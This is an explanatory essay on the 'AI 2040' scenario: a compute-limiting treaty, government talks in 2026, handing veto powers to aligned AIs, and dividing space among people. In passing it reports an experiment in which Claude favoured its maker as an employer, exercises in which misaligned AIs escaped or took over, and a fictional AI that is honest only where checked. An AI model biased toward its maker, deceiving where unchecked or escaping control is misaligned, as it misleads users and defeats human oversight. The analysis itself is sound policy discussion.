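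Politics changes more than housing does. Kokotajlo expects today's factions to fall apart and new ones to form over questions nobody argues about now. Some ideologies die out, and AIs come up with many of the new ones. Society changes more slowly than the technology because people still think at the same speed, even when their AI assistants think 100 times faster. When Rodriguez asked whether people would experience these changes positively, Kokotajlo answered, "Oh, no." He expects them to be "bewildering and scary", though possibly very good if governments handle them well.

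A lie detector that works on both people and AIs is one source of trouble. Voters can demand that politicians take a test from an independent company. Rodriguez worried about what the detector would do to friendships and workplaces. Kokotajlo thought banning it would be worse, because a government might secretly build a detector and let only its leader use it.

The story also relies on AI advisers that make politics wiser. Voters, journalists and officials use AI forecasters to predict which policies will succeed, and in Alexander's account this revives a sclerotic political system. He calls the scenario's whole middle part a "pleasant fantasy". Kokotajlo described an experiment that shows how such advice might go wrong. Researchers asked Claude to choose between a better-paid job and one the user was more passionate about. Claude recommended the better-paid job more often when Anthropic,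 Claude's maker, was the employer than when OpenAI was. Published training logs might show why, and customers could switch to a competitor, but somebody would first have to notice the bias.

Kokotajlo gives much less detail than Laine about how people without jobs spend their days. In *AI 2040*, a dividend gives them an income without the robot license or friendly employer they would need in Laine's story. But the dividend doesn't give anyone a way to get ahead through talent, and Laine expected many ambitious people to take that badly.

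The scenario also includes little about other technologies. One reader asked why implants or genetic engineering don't make people much smarter during the decade. One of the writers replied that brain implants probably won't have such a large effect, and that they would have written a different scenario if they thought otherwise.

### Could a small computer defeat the treaty?

The treaty mostly limits what people may do with huge numbers of chips, but several readers thought it should restrict the exchange of research instead. It requires researchers to publish their ideas, so if someone discovered a far more efficient way to train AI, perhaps while experimenting on small models, tens of thousands of people would soon know how to use it.

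Defenders reply that most algorithmic progress, about 90% by one reader's estimate, depends on large amounts of compute. The treaty is also meant to make companies improve their models mainly by using more compute, and a company that must publish its discoveries has less reason to look for new ones. Critics answer that sharing hasn't stopped breakthroughs. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and its competitors built their businesses on it.

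The critics of open publication have the better argument, because the team partly agrees with them. Alexander lists training on small computers as a reason to finish within a few decades. Kokotajlo also prefers adding chips to improving algorithms because an algorithm can't be uninvented. The same reasoning applies to publishing one. If the treaty fails, a government can destroy a datacenter, but it can't take back ten years of published research. Openness still helps against abuses by companies, but governments might get most of that benefit by letting inspectors in and keeping the methods secret. Others on Kokotajlo's team thought normal audits would probably be enough, but he wanted full publication because he didn't trust the auditors.

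Tom Davidson objected that the treaty lets companies build chips for years, accumulating what he calls dry tinder. If the treaty broke down and nobody destroyed the chips, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year might take a month or less. Davidson would limit new chips and let algorithms improve, because building datacenters after a deal fails takes a long time. Kokotajlo called this a very reasonable alternative. He still preferred more chips, partly because a safe training method might need ten times as much compute, and partly because he suspects that new kinds of AI go wrong more often than larger versions of familiar ones.

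The threat to destroy chips may also be weak. A country under nuclear attack has little to lose by firing back, but one that destroys its rival's datacenters would lose its own, and by the mid-2030s much of its economy would run on them. Kokotajlo wants the damage to be this severe so that nobody destroys datacenters over a trade dispute. He conceded that if AI seemed probably safe, a president might defy the threat, betting that the other countries wouldn't carry it out, and that they might just hope for the best instead of retaliating. He considers this better than the present situation, since they would at least have had several years to study the danger.

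He is more worried that regulators might approve an AI that turns out to be dangerous. He thinks this is most likely early in the treaty, before they have had time to learn.

### Would governments agree to it?

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why the American government doesn't take over the AI companies. The commenter argued that the government has the legal power, that the companies are unpopular, and that a takeover would be a simpler campaign promise than a treaty. The commenter also doubted that a government that believed superintelligence was dangerous would leave it in private hands.

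The AI Futures Project took this possibility seriously in *AI 2027*, where the President merges the leading companies' projects. Leaving it out of the new main story makes sense in a recommendation, because Plan A is meant to prevent any single group from controlling the best AI, but is less convincing as an account of what a president would do. One of the team's role-playing exercises started from an informal agreement to try something like Plan A. The players solved alignment, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with China's leader.

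The team has run about 100 exercises, and about ten began with such an agreement. These went better on average than the others. But in roughly two, the countries restricted compute without requiring openness and made little progress on alignment. A new American administration then dropped the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. In the exercises that began without an agreement, America and China quite often agree to shut down their datacenters, but usually after an AI has escaped and it is too late.

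Kokotajlo finds this somewhat hopeful because it shows that leaders under pressure accept ideas they would once have dismissed. He also points out that the Trump administration went from opposing AI regulation to issuing an order that stopped the deployment of a Claude model over security concerns. Both examples show governments acting quickly after a scare. A ten-year treaty would also require them to keep accepting its constraints when nothing had alarmed them recently.

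China might refuse a treaty as long as its leaders believe their position will improve with time. Kokotajlo thinks they could change their minds if they came to fear losing control of AI or realized they weren't going to catch up. Chip smuggling makes agreement harder, because a government that doesn't know where its own chips are can't prove that it has no secret project.

Richard Ngo, a critic of the plan, argued that domestic concern about AI might drive policy more than rivalry with China. Kokotajlo largely agreed, and now wishes the story had begun with America regulating its own companies and then asking China to follow. As a first rule, he suggested requiring the companies to use 80% of their compute for customers and 20% for research and training, instead of about half for each. He guessed that this would slow progress by 25 to 50%. It would slow China too, because Chinese companies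 copy many American ideas.

The team gives a 5 to 20% chance that something like Plan A happens. In its guide to the scenario, the company Timewell (2026) reports 3 to 15% for Plan A and 25 to 50% for Plan D, the most likely path. Even if governments carry out Plan A, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%, which he compares to Russian roulette. Combining the team's range with his estimate gives a 4 to 17% chance that the world follows the plan and avoids catastrophe. He recommends the plan anyway because he thinks that under current conditions AIs are more likely than not to turn on people.

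### The talks and calls for pacing in autumn 2026

Since the scenario was published, governments and companies have taken some steps toward it. In September 2026, America announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control".

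This is earlier than in the story, where the two countries make their deal after the 2028 election. But Plan A depends on each side counting the other's chips and inspecting its datacenters, and the leaders have announced no such measures. A channel for reporting incidents does fit Kokotajlo's picture of the treaty, which he compares to the constant contact between American and Soviet officials during the Second World War.

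In July, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Plan A needs much the same tools. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and the leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him.

In November, Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

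If five generations of models separated today's AI from superintelligence, these waits would total ten to fifteen months, a little more than the few months of delay in Plan C and far less than the decade in Plan A. The government's power to block training could lengthen the delay, depending on how officials used it. Amodei's plan relies on evaluators, while Plan A would have companies publish their methods, so Anthropic and its competitors would lose much of their advantage over smaller rivals. Kokotajlo guessed that full publication was probably the least likely part of his proposal.

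Several proposals in Congress would also let the government stop dangerous models. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the draft SAFE AI Act would allow limits on how fast AI abilities grow, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Kokotajlo has been arguing for domestic rules too. Timewell reports that Kokotajlo's team published tentative proposals in August and a one-page policy summary in September, and that he testified before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September.

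The treaty's timing may be a bigger obstacle than its details. In the interview, Kokotajlo gave an even chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, and by November his team expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The treaty in AI 2040 begins in 2029. If those forecasts are right, it would start after the intelligence explosion it is supposed to prevent. That is a strong reason to pass American rules first and negotiate the treaty once they are in force.

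## The epilogue of AI 2040: handing power to aligned AI and dividing up space

The pause in *AI 2040* ends when people become very sure that their AIs are fully aligned, which the AI Futures Project guesses could happen around 2040. Governments then hand the AIs what Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, calls the "sovereignty layer" of government and keep the "policy layer". Superintelligence comes soon afterwards, and people have to decide who owns the rest of the universe.

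### Two layers of government

Presidents and party leaders still make day-to-day decisions, but the AIs get the final say over a few that could be catastrophic, such as launching nuclear missiles. If someone attempts a coup and orders a launch for no reason, the AI that controls the missiles refuses. Alexander reasons that once the AIs are aligned, the remaining dangers come from misaligned humans, who might break a treaty, cheat in secret or start a nuclear war.

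If a president sends soldiers into a city after a flood, the AIs let the order stand even if they would have sent a different number, because that is a policy question. If the president sends soldiers to stop a vote count, the AIs block the order because it is a coup. A harder case is a president who postpones an election for six months because of an epidemic. Some constitutions allow this, but a would-be dictator might also try it. The AIs would have to judge whether the epidemic was bad enough, a question voters and courts would normally argue about.

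The treaty raises a bigger problem. Alexander counts its collapse among the dangers the handover removes. If voters elected a president who had promised to leave the treaty, the AIs would presumably have to stop the withdrawal, and a large part of foreign policy would no longer be up to the voters. A veto that covered only launches and coups would avoid this, but it wouldn't keep the treaty in force.

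The veto also depends on who can change the AIs. Alexander hopes researchers can prove that the AIs are aligned, or at least corrigible. But developers can change a corrigible AI, so anyone who gained control of the developers could remove the veto and then launch the missiles. An AI that resists changes would prevent this, but nobody could correct it if the proof contained a mistake. One compromise would be an AI that accepts changes only when many governments agree. That would depend on politics as much as on computer science. It would also make the veto hard for any one country's voters to take back, even though each refusal to launch would overrule a president they had elected.

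All of this assumes that people can tell when an AI is fully aligned. Nate Soares of MIRI doubts it. In comments collected in thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he predicts that humans working with AIs on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. He thinks Plan A's best chance is to produce evidence that frightens leaders into a full shutdown. Kokotajlo said in an interview summarized by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that ten years of research by humans alone probably wouldn't be enough, but he finds it plausible that a billion honest AIs thinking at 100 times human speed could finish the research in a few years.

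### Is 2040 too soon?

Alexander sees no need to rush from the handover to superintelligence. It is harder to prove that an alignment method will work for a superintelligence than for AIs at the level of top human experts. The intelligence explosion starts soon after the handover only because this makes a better story. If the AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure, he thinks people should give them that long, and they would probably have conquered aging by then anyway.

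The handover is harder to justify on this schedule. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why it is so fast and centralized if everything is going so well by 2038. According to another reply in the same thread, people in the story are very confident by 2040 that nobody is running a covert AI project, thanks to lie detectors and better monitoring. This strengthens the objection, because fear of hidden projects was one of the main reasons for finishing within about a decade. The treaty could still collapse, but a treaty that has lasted ten years and has ways to detect cheating is probably sturdier than a new one.

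Richard Ngo would prefer a slower handoff, and so would thezvi, who says the scenario's writers agree. The pace in 2040 is therefore part of the story, not a recommendation. In a slower handoff, governments could, for example, give the AIs a veto over nuclear launches and watch how they used it for some years before giving them any other powers.

Another commenter doubted that humans would still have a choice after ten years alongside millions of human-level AIs. A reply divided the story's answer into two claims, that monitoring can contain AIs up to the level of top human experts and that researchers can then solve alignment within a couple of years. If alignment takes longer than that, the story stays the same but lasts longer. If monitoring can't contain AIs that capable, the pause has to start with weaker AIs, which would be less help with the research.

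### A galaxy each

The superintelligences answer the philosophical questions that have answers and advise governments on how to settle the stars. Human delegates, with superintelligent assistants, openly negotiate a treaty that gives everyone a share of space, whereas in AI 2027's slowdown ending two AIs divide it up in secret.

A commenter on the announcement describes the shares as tickets, each worth on average about a ten-billionth of everything reachable from Earth. Since billions of galaxies are within reach, that is roughly one galaxy per person. According to another commenter, a paper cited in the scenario's notes estimates that six hours of the sun's total output could power the launch of probes to the whole reachable universe.

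The space governance supplement details what kind of auction should decide who gets how many galaxies. People may also sell their claims for things on Earth, so those who were rich before superintelligence end up with much more of the universe than others. The supplement's suggestions for softening this include a waiting period before anyone can sell, which it describes as somewhat paternalistic. Another plan would reserve 10% of resources for people who behaved altruistically.

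Alexander explains that the team put this material in the epilogue and the supplement, rather than the main text, because it worried that a discussion of galaxy auctions would put off "fancy Washington policymakers." The worry was reasonable. In the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter suspected that much of the scenario was already too "out there" to persuade policymakers. But the choice also means that most readers will never consider how space, which is nearly everything there is to own, would be divided. thezvi's list of the five points that people would take from Plan A includes neither the handover nor space.

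### Torture, slavery and a guard on every probe

Owners may run their galaxies more or less as they like, but some rules apply everywhere, including bans on torture and slavery. The supplement admits that torture is hard to define and that even a superintelligence might need time to work out the limits. The questions it raises include what counts as a negative experience and whether some suffering is acceptable because a very good life requires it. People accept grief as part of loving someone, and many choose painful training or childbirth.

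Digital minds make this harder. A commenter complained that the supplement barely touches on "mindcrime", the possibility that an AI could model a person in such detail that the model suffers. If so, an owner who asked for a very accurate prediction of how people would behave in a war could unintentionally torture thousands of simulated people.

The owners may also be thousands or millions of light-years from anyone who could stop them. The supplement briefly suggests putting a superintelligent guard, a "nightwatchman", on every probe to keep colonists from seizing other people's property. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops this into a fuller proposal. News from the Andromeda galaxy takes more than two million years to arrive, so punishment after the fact is useless. The guard therefore travels with the settlers, stays stronger than anyone in the colony, and checks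 what their computers are doing. It lets probes leave only with a copy of itself on board. Otherwise, it should let the colonists govern themselves.

The case for guards rests on the sheer number of colonies. A billion galaxies with a million settled stars each would contain 10¹⁵ colonies. If each had a one-in-a-trillion chance of doing something monstrous, about a thousand would do it. Guards that also failed once in a trillion times would cut the expected number of disasters to 10¹⁵ × 10⁻¹² × 10⁻¹², or one billionth. But this works only if the guards fail independently. If they all had the same bug, they could all fail at once, and a guard strong enough to control a colony could do great harm itself. Forethought suggests building guards to different designs, but notes that this makes it more likely that at least one design is flawed.

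The essay would probably oppose its own idea without a guarantee that the guards would enforce only a narrow code. It also calls for legitimate authorities to be able to update the code, for example after a vote. A vote that included Andromeda would take about five million years to count and announce, so the first version of the code would probably decide most things for a very long time.

The bans don't stop settlers from freezing their own beliefs. One commenter objected to giving large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. Another replied that the obvious alternative was an all-out war of ideas and that live-and-let-live had worked better than most other settlements of religious conflict. The second commenter expected dogmatic settlers to change within a few thousand years. Wei Dai asked what would stop believers from telling their AIs to keep them faithful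 forever, partly to show loyalty to one another. Religions have changed over the centuries partly because children doubt what their parents taught them, and an AI tutor could prevent that doubt without breaking either ban. One commenter suggested a right to leave, but it would help only people who still wanted to leave.

### A rich underclass

The harshest criticism of the epilogue is that it accepts permanent inequality. One reader argued that its future would turn the distribution of wealth at one moment into ownership of the cosmos forever, leaving most people in a permanent underclass, though rich by 2026 standards. The reader would still be grateful for this future and ranked it among the best few percent of likely outcomes, but didn't want anyone to treat the inequality as acceptable.

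The reader's main argument is that owning more galaxies brings a longer life as well as more luxury. A thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, and more energy allows more computing, which allows more years of life. On this view, the owner of one galaxy must die about a thousand times sooner than the owner of a thousand.

This is less alarming given how much energy stars provide. A star like the sun gives off about 10⁴⁴ joules over its lifetime, and a human body uses about 100 watts, so one star could power one person for roughly 4 × 10³⁴ years. A galaxy has many millions of stars. The gap would matter to someone who wanted trillions of descendants or copies, but hardly to someone who just wanted a very long life. The people at real risk are those who sell their whole claim or are born after the tickets have been handed out.

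It is uncertain how many people would sell. A commenter thought that tickets would flood the market and that there might not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority of people. If buyers spent a fifth of all the wealth on Earth and half of humanity sold, each seller would get 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 times the average person's wealth. If only one person in twenty sold, each would get four times the average. Because the price rises as sellers become scarcer, a reluctant public might sell slowly but still end up selling many tickets.

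Russia's privatization in the 1990s is a discouraging precedent. Citizens received vouchers for shares in state companies, most sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled the companies. But many of those Russians were poor and needed cash. People who receive a citizen's dividend would be under less pressure to sell.

Several people defend the unequal outcome. One commentator found it perfectly fine if Larry Page's heirs owned galaxies while everyone else lived on the equivalent of $10 million a year, as long as politics stayed stable and people could enjoy their money in peace. A harsher commenter thought ordinary people would waste a galaxy, as a lapdog would waste an inherited mansion. That argument is weak in a world with superintelligence, because an ordinary owner's AI could manage a galaxy as well as a billionaire's could.

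A better objection to the defenders is that if twenty people owned 99% of the universe, their tastes would determine what nearly all of it became. One commenter compared this to an AI that spares the solar system and turns everything else into paperclips. People on Earth would be fine in both cases, but an enormous amount of possible value could be lost.

Inequality also affects how people behave beforehand. If whatever someone owns when superintelligence arrives is theirs forever, they have every reason to grab as much as they can first and to fight safety rules that might delay a payday. The supplement's writers see a similar danger, that people who expect the future to be divided by bargaining power will jockey for position instead of cooperating to reduce risk. The critic accepts their view that large-scale redistribution is politically impossible and looks for ways around it. Others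 have suggested further options:

| Proposal | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Shares nobody can sell | Bans on selling, pledging or leasing one's claim, like existing bans on organ sales | Blocks trades that both sides want |
| Release in stages, from the epilogue's writers | A tenth of resources straight away, another tenth after 100 years, the next after 1,000, and so on | Later shares could come extremely late |
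| Release by distance | The first 1,000 light-years now, each further shell by a later contest or civic process | People could copy themselves to win more |
| A reward for altruists, from the epilogue's writers | 10% of resources for people who behaved altruistically | People would fake altruism to qualify |
| Delay | No permanent decisions about space yet | Someone might start taking resources anyway |

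The staged releases do the most for people who aren't born yet. But if each wait were ten times as long as the last, the tenth share would come after ten billion years. By then the expansion of the universe would have carried many galaxies out of reach, unless probes had already arrived to hold them in trust. Releasing space by distance would open too little at first. A radius of 1,000 light-years covers only a small part of the Milky Way, and Andromeda would be in about the 2,500th shell. To stop people from multiplying to win later contests, the critic suggested treating a person's clones as one entity.

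Delay is the simplest option. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends putting off decisions about space and making new global arrangements explicitly temporary. If everyone waits, a delay of a few years would lose only a tiny fraction of what is reachable in space. But a country that took the solar system's unclaimed resources in the meantime could turn a temporary lead into a permanent one, so a delay would need enforcement too.

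The whole dispute also assumes that property rights survive. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that they are entries in government databases, backed by force, and that a superintelligence with much more force would have no reason to respect them. A commenter on it agreed that a misaligned AI would leave everyone with nothing and that an AI devoted to the good of humanity might redistribute everything. But they thought AI could well turn out to be aligned as it is now, following its developers' instructions, in which case property might last.

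*Dos Capital* lists the conditions under which inequality grows without limit. They include AI replacing all human labor, people still owning the capital and being able to invest it sensibly, and governments respecting property at any scale without redistributing much. *AI 2040* deliberately includes most of these conditions. Today voters can raise taxes on a fortune if they come to resent it. Later voters might not be able to if the AIs in the sovereignty layer and the guards on the probes treated property as part of the code they enforce. Equality could therefore depend more on whether taxing galaxies counts as policy or sovereignty than on how the tickets are distributed at the start.

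### Leaving the questions to the AIs

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement found these plans odd because superintelligences that can work out exactly what torture is can probably solve most other important philosophical problems soon afterwards. The delegates could therefore ask them what an ideal civilization among the galaxies would look like before negotiating the treaty, instead of settling on auctions and tickets themselves.

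One of the scenario's writers mostly agreed, replying that using the AIs to solve these problems is "basically the right move" and that in practice people should mostly hand the questions over to them. The team wrote out concrete solutions to show what the answers might look like. The auctions are therefore closer to illustrations than proposals, which weakens the charge that the team endorses a permanent underclass. The critic's reply still has some force, because policymakers who read the epilogue may treat its example as the accepted plan.

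Another commenter mentioned coherent extrapolated volition, an older idea that an AI should give people what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer. One participant hadn't raised it for this scenario because it was hard to explain in a paragraph that an ordinary intelligent reader would find fair. People also worry that a version of themselves that had thought for a thousand years might be a stranger. The participant suggested asking what those future selves would do to help the present person, and acting only where many simulated futures agreed.

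The original commenter also said that the scenario never explains how the AIs became good at philosophy. The writer conceded that this may be very difficult to achieve and won't necessarily happen by default, and that the team should have thought and written about it more carefully. In Plan A, the hope is that many people will work with human-level AIs for years and make progress together.

It is hard to train AIs in philosophy because trainers can't check the answers. They can check whether code runs or a proof is valid, but they can only judge whether an argument about suffering sounds right. For the same reason, Agent-3 in *AI 2027* learns to be honest only where its trainers can check. Even a perfectly loyal AI could give confident, persuasive and wrong answers about which minds can suffer, and its owners would act on them. Testing the AIs on questions philosophers have already settled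 would help a little, but there are few of those, and the AIs will have read the answers.
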